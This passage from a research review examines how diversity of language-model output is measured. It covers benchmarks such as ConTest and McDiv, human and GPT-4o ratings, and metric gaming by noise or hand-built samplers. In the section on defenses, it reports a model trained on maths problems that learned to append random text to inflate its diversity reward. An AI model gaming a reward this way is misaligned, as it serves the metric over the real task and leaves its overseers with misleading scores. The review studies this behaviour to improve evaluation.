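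Solati Dehkordi and Lampos propose DivLM, which trains the base model on fiction and then rewards variety in genre, tone, style and names, but only for stories that pass a quality threshold. Training raised the model's embedding distance from 0.125 to 0.226, closing more than half of the gap in variety with human-written stories for the same prompts, which had a distance of 0.297. Relevance fell only slightly, with prompt adherence going from 0.997 to 0.981.

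## Which measures can tell a varied set of responses from a repetitive one?

Tevet and Berant tested measures on hundreds of response sets whose diversity they controlled, which avoided the problem of having only a few systems to rank. They varied one setting, the diversity parameter, and calculated its rank correlation with each measure's scores. Human ratings can be tested the same way.

The three tasks were adding an ending to a four-sentence story, replying to a comment on Reddit and completing a three-word prompt. The story leaves the least room for variety and the three-word prompt leaves the most.

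### Sets that differ in temperature

In the decoding test, DecTest, the diversity parameter is the sampling temperature. Tevet and Berant generated sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. In one story, John smells burning, sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. Most of the endings generated for it at a temperature of 0.25 are "It was a fire." The endings at 1.1 include "It turned out to be a mechanic" and "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was."

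Khoriaty and colleagues reran this test to see how well conditional surprise follows temperature. Their score multiplies aₙ, the surprise of a response after the scoring model has processed the others, by a coherence factor C. The table shows rank correlations with temperature. Distinct-n is averaged over runs of one to five words, the embedding score is based on the average similarity between responses, and the ratings come from Tevet and Berant's workers.

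| Measure | Three-word prompts | Replies | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.917 | 0.894 | 0.758 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.747 | 0.801 | 0.645 |
| aₙ alone | 0.932 | 0.924 | 0.779 |
| C × aₙ | 0.847 | 0.771 | 0.763 |
| People's ratings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

In most cases, the full score follows temperature less closely than aₙ does, because coherence falls as the temperature rises. Khoriaty and colleagues treat the correlation with temperature as a sanity check, not as evidence that their score measures diversity, because temperature directly controls the entropy of a model's choices and aₙ is a kind of entropy.

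Distinct-n followed temperature more closely than people's ratings did, and Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes wording, not content. But the gap nearly disappeared in another of their experiments, where workers saw two sets made at different temperatures and judged which was more diverse. The workers' judgments had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.89 with the temperature difference, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 for distinct-n. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from the difficulty of rating a single set.

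Rank correlation can also hide the point at which a measure stops responding. One of Tevet and Berant's scores, which compares the word sequences in each pair of responses, ranked the sets of replies by temperature better than people did (a rank correlation of 0.89 against 0.81). But the score was already high at low temperatures, and its Pearson correlation, which measures how closely a relationship follows a straight line, was 0.60, against 0.77 for people.

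The results also depend on which setting the researcher varies. Tevet and Berant repeated the test with top-k sampling, which draws from the k most probable tokens, for values of k from 1 to 30,000. On story endings, no measure had a correlation above 0.23 with the logarithm of k. A likely reason is that k had little effect on the variety of these endings, in which case the low correlations can't be used to judge the measures.

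### Sets that differ in meaning

For the content test, ConTest, a human worker wrote five responses to each context, as different as possible in content and structure. The same worker then picked one of the five and rephrased it five times, keeping the content and changing the wording. This gave each context one varied set and one repetitive set. The replies beginning "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" quoted at the start of this report form a repetitive set.

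ConTest contains 200 sets for each task, half varied and half repetitive. Tevet and Berant later collected about 6,000 sets in the same way and published them as McDiv. The labels come from the instructions given to the workers, not from ratings of the sets, so five similar replies still count as varied if the worker was asked for variety but ran out of ideas.

Because there are only two kinds of set, accuracy can be reported as well as correlation. A program tries every cut-off on a measure's scale, classes the sets above it as varied and the rest as repetitive, and reports the accuracy at the best cut-off. A useless measure scores 0.5, or slightly more because the program picks the cut-off after seeing the labels.

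The table gives Khoriaty and colleagues' results on McDiv and on McDiv_nuggets, about 3,000 sets that Tevet and Berant selected from McDiv.

| Collection and task | Distinct-n | Sentence embeddings | Conditional surprise (C × aₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDiv, three-word prompts | 0.746 | 0.897 | 0.846 |
| McDiv, replies | 0.738 | 0.830 | 0.724 |
| McDiv, story endings | 0.744 | 0.867 | 0.717 |
| McDiv_nuggets, three-word prompts | 0.514 | 0.850 | 0.785 |
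| McDiv_nuggets, replies | 0.507 | 0.758 | 0.649 |
| McDiv_nuggets, story endings | 0.510 | 0.803 | 0.634 |

Embeddings did best in every row. Conditional surprise came fairly close on the three-word prompts, but on the full McDiv it was slightly less accurate than distinct-n for replies and story endings. It clearly beat distinct-n on all three tasks only in the subset.

People did better than any automatic measure on ConTest. Tevet and Berant averaged ten ratings per set, and the best cut-off on those averages correctly classified 95% of the story sets, 89% of the prompt sets and 81% of the reply sets. Embeddings reached 90%, 81% and 79%, nearly as good as people on replies.

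### Why distinct-n scores near chance on the subset

Tevet and Berant selected McDiv_nuggets so that distinct-n would fail on it. They wanted a harder test, in which variety of wording doesn't predict variety of meaning. They sorted all the sets by distinct-n score, divided the sorted list into groups of 40 and drew equal numbers of varied and repetitive sets from each group. A group with 35 varied and 5 repetitive sets could contribute at most five of each. After this selection, a set's distinct-n score barely predicts whether it is labeled varied or repetitive.

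The accuracy of 0.51 therefore results from how the examples were selected and is not a finding about distinct-n. Accuracy on the full McDiv, about 0.74, is a fairer measure, although that test is also hard for distinct-n because the workers varied their wording in both kinds of set. Selecting examples in the same way against embedding similarity would reduce its accuracy to chance.

(Tevet and Berant's own tables put distinct-n at 0.49 on the subset and as low as 0.46 on a sample of it. Neither figure is possible under their definition, because a cut-off that puts every set in the larger class gets at least half of them right.)

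The subset can still show whether a measure detects something that distinct-n doesn't. On three-word prompts, the rank correlation with the labels fell from 0.796 on the full McDiv to 0.728 on the subset for embeddings, and from 0.729 to 0.636 for conditional surprise. Most of what these measures detect on this task is therefore separate from word overlap. On story endings, the correlation for conditional surprise fell much further, from 0.523 to 0.317, while for embeddings it fell from 0.753 to 0.633.

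The subset puts every measure that overlaps with distinct-n at a disadvantage, so it can't show which measure works best on ordinary text or how distinct-n compares with any other measure.

### Detecting paraphrases

The repetitive sets consist of paraphrases, so these tests mainly measure how well a score detects paraphrase. Tevet and Berant used embeddings from a network trained to judge how similar two sentences are, which suits this task.

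Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, measured the diversity of a set of replies with an existing natural language inference model, which predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They ran the model on every pair of replies, in both directions. Each contradiction adds 1 to the score, each implication subtracts 1, and neutral pairs add nothing. Five replies give 20 ordered pairs, so the score can run from −20 to 20. Another version weights each pair by the model's confidence in its prediction.

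A measure can do well on one test and badly on the other. On the ConTest replies, the weighted score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the labels, compared with 0.59 for embeddings, 0.34 for distinct-n and 0.63 for people. The confidence intervals of the inference score, embeddings and people overlap, so their order is uncertain. On the DecTest replies, the weighted score's correlation with temperature was 0.44, compared with 0.89 for distinct-n.

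Stasaski and Hearst built the score on the idea that contradictions indicate diversity, but their results suggest that implications matter more. The number of implications in a set had a rank correlation of −0.65 with people's diversity ratings, compared with 0.46 for the number of contradictions. The unweighted score, which combines the two, reached 0.63, so including contradictions did not improve on counting implications alone. ConTest's repetitive sets contain many paraphrases, which imply one another.

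Language models often repeat themselves in other ways. Ten stories could follow the same plot with different names and settings, without any sentence in one implying a sentence in another. Neither ConTest nor McDiv was designed to include sets like this, so high accuracy on them doesn't guarantee that a measure would detect the repetition.

### A flaw in the paraphrased sets

In the story endings, responses in the repetitive sets were also less predictable than those in the varied sets, a difference unrelated to repetition. Khoriaty and colleagues found this by scoring each response given only the story. In a sample of 200 sets from McDiv_nuggets, responses had an average surprise of 1.154 bits per byte in the repetitive sets and 0.977 in the varied sets. The gap remained when they compared responses of similar length, except among the longest.

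They attribute it to the workers' choice of which response to paraphrase, since the paraphrased endings tend to be specific or dramatic. For example, one set repeats the idea that Harry scored the winning point, and its first response, "He scored winner", has 1.777 bits per byte. A typical response from a varied set, "Joel fired the cook when things went too far downhill", has 0.783. Another possible cause is awkward wording, since it is hard to write the same sentence five ways.

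The flaw affects the two parts of the conditional surprise score in opposite ways. More surprising responses raise aₙ for the repetitive sets, which works against the correct answer. They also lower the coherence factor, which reduces those sets' scores and so happens to favor the correct answer.

On the story endings in the subset, the coherence factor alone was 64.3% accurate, aₙ alone was 55.7% accurate, and their product, the full score, was 63.4% accurate. The coherence factor is computed from responses scored one at a time, so it can't detect repetition, yet it was as accurate as the full score. The full score did have a higher rank correlation (0.317 against 0.251). On three-word prompts, the full score was much more accurate than the coherence factor (78.5% against 56.7%), and aₙ alone was 70.5% accurate.

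Khoriaty and colleagues also chose their formula after seeing how it performed on all of Tevet and Berant's data, with none held out for a final check, and they warn that their results may be too optimistic. The main alternative was a score based on the total drop in surprise as responses accumulate. On the three-word prompts in the subset, the chosen formula scored a randomly picked varied set above a randomly picked repetitive one 87% of the time, compared with 30% for the alternative.

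They say the alternative failed because five responses give the scoring model too little to learn from, but that would produce a figure near 50%. At 30%, the alternative ranked the sets backwards, which makes sense because surprise drops most when later responses repeat earlier ones. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, so choosing between these two formulas probably inflated the results very little. Multiplying by the coherence factor is more doubtful, because the factor benefits from the flaw in the paraphrased sets.

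The OLMo-2 test described earlier avoids this problem, but it has no labels for individual sets.

Khoriaty and colleagues also tried a larger scoring model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did worse than Qwen2.5-3B in 11 of 12 comparisons. They call the comparison preliminary because the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and because they ran it before fixing a bug in their program.

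### Testing measures on good and bad text

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* tested 12 measures on sets of four sentences that three language models each wrote from a short list of words, such as "dog", "throw", "frisbee" and "catch". The researchers made some sets less varied by replacing sentences with paraphrases, and made poor-quality sets with grammatical nonsense, misplaced nouns or all the words in random order.

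They asked GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to rate each set's diversity from 1 to 5, and used these ratings for the labels instead of relying on instructions. They averaged five ratings per set and dropped pairs whose averages differed by less than 0.5. Both sets in a pair had the same level of quality. A measure's accuracy is the percentage of remaining pairs for which it picks the same set as GPT-4o, so guessing gives 50%.

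The table shows four of the measures. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses share word sequences, so it is reversed here to make a higher score mean more diversity. The Vendi score is the effective number of different sentences, calculated here from the similarity of their embeddings.

| Measure | GPT-4-turbo, good text | Qwen2.5, good text | Llama 3.1, good text | GPT-4-turbo, poor text | Qwen2.5, poor text | Llama 3.1, poor text |
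|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU-3 | 73.5 | 68.4 | 66.6 | 27.6 | 35.3 | 39.8 |
| Distinct-4 | 61.7 | 58.6 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 79.4 | 66.6 |
| Count entropy, word pairs | 59.2 | 57.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 88.5 | 74.4 |
| Vendi score, embeddings | 80.2 | 72.3 | 76.9 | 81.1 | 88.2 | 69.8 |

The study concludes that measures of wording are reliable on good text but often fail on poor text. This is true of self-BLEU and a Vendi score computed from word sequences, which both did worse than guessing on poor text. But distinct-4 and count entropy were more accurate on poor text than on good text. Count entropy was no better than guessing on good text for Llama's sentences, but it beat every embedding measure on Llama's poor text.

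The study's average scores make this hard to explain. On average, distinct-4 and count entropy ranked the three kinds of damaged set in GPT-4-turbo's poor text in the same order as self-BLEU did, so one would expect all three measures to be similarly accurate. The distinct-4 result on poor text is therefore less certain than the rest of the table.

The advantage of embeddings also varied by task. When models had to explain why a statement such as "a shark interviews a fish" makes no sense, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o on 77.3% of pairs and the embedding-based Vendi score did so on 77.4%. When they had to describe how two concepts are related, self-BLEU agreed on 59.7% and the Vendi score on 67.2%.

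### How the researchers checked GPT-4o's labels

The researchers first asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse. It chose the second set 87% of the time, even after they shuffled the order, so they had it rate each set separately. They also gave it eight example pairs on which three trained annotators had agreed most closely.

Five trained annotators then compared 70 pairs of sets. On average, GPT-4o agreed with them on 80.6% of the judgments at the best of six temperature settings and 77.4% at the worst.

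The annotators did not agree closely. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If they chose each position about half the time, two annotators would have agreed on about 73% of pairs. GPT-4o therefore probably agreed with a typical annotator more often than the annotators agreed with each other.

All 70 pairs contained good text, so nobody checked the labels for poor text, where the study's most striking result appears. GPT-4o's instructions also said that variety should not reduce realism or common sense, so it may have favored readable nonsense over scrambled words. Self-BLEU gives scrambled words a high score, which could explain why it agreed with GPT-4o less often than chance. This low agreement is a failure of Self-BLEU only if scrambled text should not count as diverse.

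*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* also compares a language model's diversity judgments with people's. It reports that the two were highly correlated and agreed on most of its 18 prompts. This is a weaker check than the one on 70 pairs.

### How reliable are people's ratings?

Tevet and Berant found in pilot experiments that writing quality affected diversity ratings, so they designed the main study to separate the two. Each worker first wrote a response to the context, to make sure they had read it, then rated the quality of one response in the set. They rated the set's diversity last, with an instruction to ignore quality. Tevet and Berant limited sets to ten responses because people found larger sets hard to judge. They used ten ratings per set, the smallest number that gave stable results with 200 sets.

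Asking for more detailed judgments didn't help much. When workers rated the similarity of each pair of replies instead of the whole set, the cost rose from $360 to $1,120 and the correlation with temperature fell from 0.81 to 0.74.

They also asked workers to rate form and content separately on ConTest. Ratings of form should hardly correlate with the labels, because the workers who wrote the sets varied their wording in both kinds of set. The correlation was 0.35 for story endings and 0.40 for three-word prompts, but 0.56 for replies, close to the 0.63 for ratings of overall diversity. Distinct-n also correlated with the labels on replies, at 0.34, so the wording probably did differ somewhat between the two kinds. The rest of the correlation suggests that people find it hard to rate wording without being influenced by meaning.

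Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suspect the same effect in their short-story study because people's ratings differed from their automatic score. People rated DivLM's stories 31% higher for diversity than DDPO's, which were mostly unfinished. DivLM led by only 10.5% on the automatic score, which combines variety in genre, tone, style and names. DivLM was trained on that score, so one would expect its lead there to be larger than in people's ratings.

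Another possible explanation is that unfinished stories really offered raters less variety, since raters can't credit a story for an original ending if it stops too early. The study compared only three systems, which differed in many ways besides quality. A clearer test would keep the ideas in a set the same and vary only how well the stories are written. With 90 ratings per system, the small gap in diversity between DDPO and DQO is too uncertain to support any conclusion.

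People also disagree about the components of variety. In the same study, annotators labeled 100 stories and agreed 97% of the time on quality questions, such as whether a story was complete, but only 81% of the time on genre and 85% on tone.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos propose making automatic diversity scores depend on quality, so that they match people's judgments more closely. Such scores would also reproduce people's bias against badly written sets. A researcher who wants to measure variety alone could compare only sets of similar quality, as the commonsense study did, or have raters judge quality first and then ignore it when judging variety.

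## Can a model score well by producing noise?

Suppose a program writes ten responses of 100 tokens each, picking every token at random with equal odds from a vocabulary of 50,000. The responses would be unreadable, but they would still get almost the highest possible score on most of the measures described so far.

| Measure | Random tokens | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.990 | 1 |
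| Distinct-2 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Count entropy, single tokens | 6.89 | 6.91 |
| Next-token entropy | 10.82 | 10.82 |
| Branching factor | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Count-based scores for random tokens fall slightly short of the maximum only because a few tokens recur by chance. Using probabilities avoids depending on a single sample, but noise still scores well because entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, whether or not the text makes sense. Niu and Bansal saw a milder form of this problem when training with AvgOut led to typing errors.

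No trained model writes noise at ordinary settings, but raising the temperature brings any model's output closer to it. A measure that closely follows temperature, as distinct-n did in Tevet and Berant's test, therefore counts some of the resulting errors as extra diversity.

### Why a higher temperature adds errors along with variety

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, separate valid next tokens from invalid ones. A token is valid if at least one acceptable response can follow from it. Nobody can check every continuation, so they make the model use the token and then finish the response by always taking the most probable next token. A second language model grades the response for grammar, meaning and overall quality, and the token counts as valid if the grades pass a threshold.

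Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried different next tokens for a story that began with "In". The top-ranked token, "2045", led to a story graded 10 out of 10, as did "Obsidian" at rank 201, "ebriated" at rank 507 (making "Inebriated") and "Darth" at rank 35,007. But the token at rank 208 led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which got 7, and a Chinese fragment at rank 508 got 5. A cut-off that keeps "Inebriated" therefore also keeps "Ineeded". The researchers call this a failure of order calibration, and it limits every sampling method that keeps only the top-ranked tokens.

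To see how much diversity such methods lose, they sampled only from tokens labeled valid during the first two steps. The embeddings of the responses were 0.40 apart on average. The average was 0.33 for top-k sampling, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for nucleus sampling, each at its most diverse setting that kept at least 80% of responses valid. The scores varied by 0.12 to 0.15 around these averages, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

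The labels also contain errors. The grading model agreed with human graders 80.9% of the time on 100 texts. With mistakes at that rate, some tokens ranked among the invalid ones would be wrongly labeled valid, so the ranking may separate valid from invalid tokens better than it appears to.

The second problem, which they call a failure of shape calibration, is that next-token distributions have a sharp head and a heavy tail. A few tokens hold most of the probability, and a huge number of others hold a tiny amount each. For example, two valid tokens might have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.09, while 10,000 invalid tokens share the remaining 0.01.

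| Temperature | Probability of an invalid token | Effective number of valid tokens | Effective number of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.36 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 9% | 1.47 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 47% | 1.60 | 192 |
| 2 | 89% | 1.74 | 5,419 |

Raising the temperature makes the second valid token more likely relative to the first, but it also raises the probability of each of the 10,000 invalid tokens. The last column shows this step's contribution to an untrimmed branching factor, which rises more than 3,000-fold while the number of useful choices barely changes.

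Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit on diversity in the favorable case where every valid token ranks above every invalid one. Validity is the total probability of valid responses, and diversity is the effective number of valid responses divided by their actual number. If each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the one ranked above it, keeping the probability of invalid tokens small requires a steep drop, which also makes the valid tokens' probabilities unequal. As the required validity approaches 100%, diversity can be at most (1/2)^n, where n is the number of steps with more than one valid token. With ten such steps, the limit is below 0.1%.

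The trade-off can be checked on prompts with a known set of answers. When Olmo-3-7B-Instruct was asked for random digits, every sequence should have been equally likely, but a few sequences were orders of magnitude more probable than the rest. The trade-off became steeper as the sequences grew from two digits to four. When asked for a random US state, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked the valid tokens first. A cut-off at the true number of valid tokens at each step gave valid and evenly spread answers, but top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling did not cut off at that point.

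### Can perplexity catch the noise?

One precaution is to report a quality score beside the diversity score. Diffusion language models refine many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Researchers who study them usually report generative perplexity, the perplexity of the generated text under a separate scoring model, typically GPT-2 Large. Uniformly random tokens score very badly on this measure, but repetitive text scores well, so researchers also report the count entropy of single tokens within each text, averaged over texts.

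*Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) shows why perplexity alone misleads. The average surprise of generated text under the scoring model equals the generator's entropy plus its divergence from the scoring model. A generator can therefore lower its perplexity by becoming less varied, without getting closer to the scoring model. In the paper's comparison of three diffusion models, small changes in temperature reversed the ranking, although the count entropies stayed within about 0.3 of one another. The paper recommends plotting perplexity against count entropy over a range of temperatures and comparing models at equal entropy. This assumes that count entropy within texts ranks generators in the same order as the entropy of their whole distribution over texts.

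Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, built generators that break this assumption. Their four samplers need no training, only counts of common tokens and phrases:

- Periodic lists the 400 most common tokens in order and starts again, up to 1,024 tokens. Every text it produces is identical.
- Mirror draws 512 tokens at random from the 5,000 most common and then copies them as the second half.
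- Phrase bank strings together random five-token phrases from the 5,000 most common.
- Independent draws picks each token at random from the 64 most common.

The table compares them with human web text and two trained diffusion models, Plaid and MDLM. Self-BLEU is higher when the texts share more word sequences, and MAUVE is 1 when the generated texts match human ones.

| Source | Generative perplexity | Count entropy within texts | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
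|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 |
| Periodic | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
| Independent draws | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |

Periodic has a lower perplexity than Plaid and the highest count entropy in the table. Its perplexity is probably low because the scoring model can copy the list after the first pass, and 624 of the 1,024 tokens are repeats. Its count entropy is high because each text uses 400 tokens almost equally often.

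The evidence is weaker for the last two samplers because a careful reader would notice that their count entropy is far below the lowest value for any trained model in the study, 5.18. Periodic's 5.93 is also above the 5.2 to 5.7 range that Pynadath and colleagues found for most human texts. But Franca and Tong also tried lists of other lengths, and some had entropies between 5.18 and 5.64 with perplexities of 4.73 to 7.14, far lower than that of human text. In a comparison at equal count entropy, these lists would beat any trained model.

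A generator gets the lowest possible perplexity by always writing the text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability. This perplexity is lower than that of the scoring model's own samples. The same strategy works for any score that grades texts one at a time and averages the grades, including human ratings, because repeating the best-graded text always gives the highest average.

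Trained models can also tend this way. CoBit-M had the lowest perplexity of the trained models (19.3), but its Self-BLEU was 0.545 and it came last among them in the comparisons with human text.

### The proposed remedy and the human comparisons

Franca and Tong suggest adding position-wise entropy, which measures how much the token at each position varies across texts. It is zero for Periodic, but Mirror passes this check because its tokens at any one position vary as much as independent draws. Dividing perplexity by the exponential of position-wise entropy removes Periodic's advantage, but gives Mirror a better score than any trained diffusion model in the study.

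They therefore recommend using several measures together: pairwise preferences from a language model, both kinds of entropy, and comparisons with human text such as MAUVE. They also propose fitting one compressor to human text and another to generated text, then counting the extra bits per byte each uses to encode the other's text. For a model called ELF-M, the generated text took 0.050 extra bits per byte under the human compressor, while human text took 0.181 under ELF-M's. ELF-M's text is therefore realistic but less varied than human writing. These compressors use at most 2.5 bytes of preceding text, so they mainly test spelling and short word patterns.

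Nine people compared pairs of texts from the twelve trained models and human writers, reading the first 35 words of each. Franca and Tong left out the four samplers because their incoherence is obvious, so the 300 human judgments don't directly test the gaming result. Three of the four language models used as judges placed all four samplers below every trained model, while the fourth rated 93% of its comparisons as ties.

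People rated human text third, 73 points behind ELF-M. On this scale, that gap means ELF-M would win about 60% of direct comparisons with human text, but with roughly 46 comparisons per source, the gap could be due to chance. Ratings from Nemotron, the most decisive language-model judge, had a rank correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings. Among trained models, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Nemotron's ratings, so it remains a reasonable sign of fluency when no generator has collapsed or exploited it.

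### A watermark that raises distinct-n and perplexity

A watermark is a hidden pattern in generated text that identifies its source. Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, create one by using a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary into two halves at every step, without regard to meaning. They add 6 to the raw scores of one half and take the highest-scoring token. This multiplies the probability of tokens in that half by about 400 relative to the other half, so a token from the other half is chosen only if it was originally about 400 times as probable as any token in the favored half.

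Llama 2 7B wrote about 7,000 texts with a watermark and 7,000 without, each 200 tokens long. The watermarked texts had higher distinct-1 and distinct-2 and fewer repeated three-word sequences, and differences in length can't explain the gain. Their median perplexity, measured with a larger model, was 9.58, compared with 4.22 for the texts without the watermark.

Janas and colleagues conclude that the watermark adds variety in phrasing without obvious damage, partly because a language-model judge slightly preferred the watermarked texts, choosing them in 49.0% of pairs at 127 tokens and the ordinary texts in 39.7%. But the judge saw texts from Mistral 7B Instruct, not the Llama texts whose perplexity had doubled. It also rated how believable each text was as a human-written review or post, not whether it was accurate. In one printed Llama sample, the blues singer Lead Belly writes a song in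 the 1860s, about two decades before he was born. There is no matching sample without the watermark, so the watermark may not have caused this error.

Perplexity measures how unexpected the words are, so it detects a change that looks like pure improvement when measured by distinct-n alone. It doesn't distinguish fresh word choices from wrong ones, and good human writing can also have high perplexity.

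### What each defense misses

Khoriaty and colleagues' coherence factor, C, lowers a set's diversity score when its responses are individually improbable, which works against pure noise. Their measure would also give Periodic a low score, because a tenth identical text is almost perfectly predictable. But a single incoherent response among ten lowers C only partly, because C is an average over the responses. Khoriaty and colleagues expected such a response to push C towards zero. In their test with Qwen, ten coherent texts in several formats had a C of 0.59 and a conditional surprise of 0.31. If random characters replaced one of the ten and the other nine stayed as predictable as before, C would fall only to about 0.37, while the average conditional surprise would rise to about 0.95. The score would nearly double, from 0.18 to 0.35.

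A separate quality or relevance score distinguishes quality from diversity, but it can miss noise if it defines quality too narrowly. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* describes a model trained on school mathematics problems with a quality reward that checked only the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then add random text, which made its responses look more diverse. The researchers multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between prompt and response, and the model switched to random text that was superficially related to the prompt. The problem didn't occur when a reward model graded the whole response.

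Other researchers give credit for diversity only to good responses. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), rewarding variety among all responses or only the wrong ones severely reduced test performance and made responses much longer. Rewarding it only among correct responses largely avoided this. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a prompt-dependent quality threshold and penalizes tricks involving length, language and formatting. Above such a threshold, any difference between responses earns credit, whether or not a reader would value it.

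Counting only valid options excludes noise more directly. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) divides the number of valid responses with different meanings by the total number of responses, so pure nonsense scores zero. But ten valid responses that express two ideas score 0.2, and so do two valid responses with different ideas alongside eight nonsense ones. The score alone doesn't show whether a system is repetitive or unreliable. Karouzos and colleagues avoid this by reporting diversity among all responses and among correct ones, and treating the difference as variety that comes from errors.

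Banayeeanzade and colleagues also use two numbers, diversity and validity, and both are necessary. A program that draws three tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a diversity of 1 on the random-digit task, because all the valid sequences are equally likely. Only its validity, about 8 in a trillion, shows that its output is noise. Their method also treats all valid responses as equally desirable, which suits random digits better than stories.

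People recognize noise quickly but can easily miss repetition across texts because each text looks fine by itself, as Hashimoto and colleagues pointed out. A test based on only the first 35 words would pass a fluent text that began repeating itself halfway through. Human grades also depend on the instructions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues told both their human graders and their grading model to count any non-English text as a grammar error, so a good story that included a line of Spanish dialogue could count as invalid.
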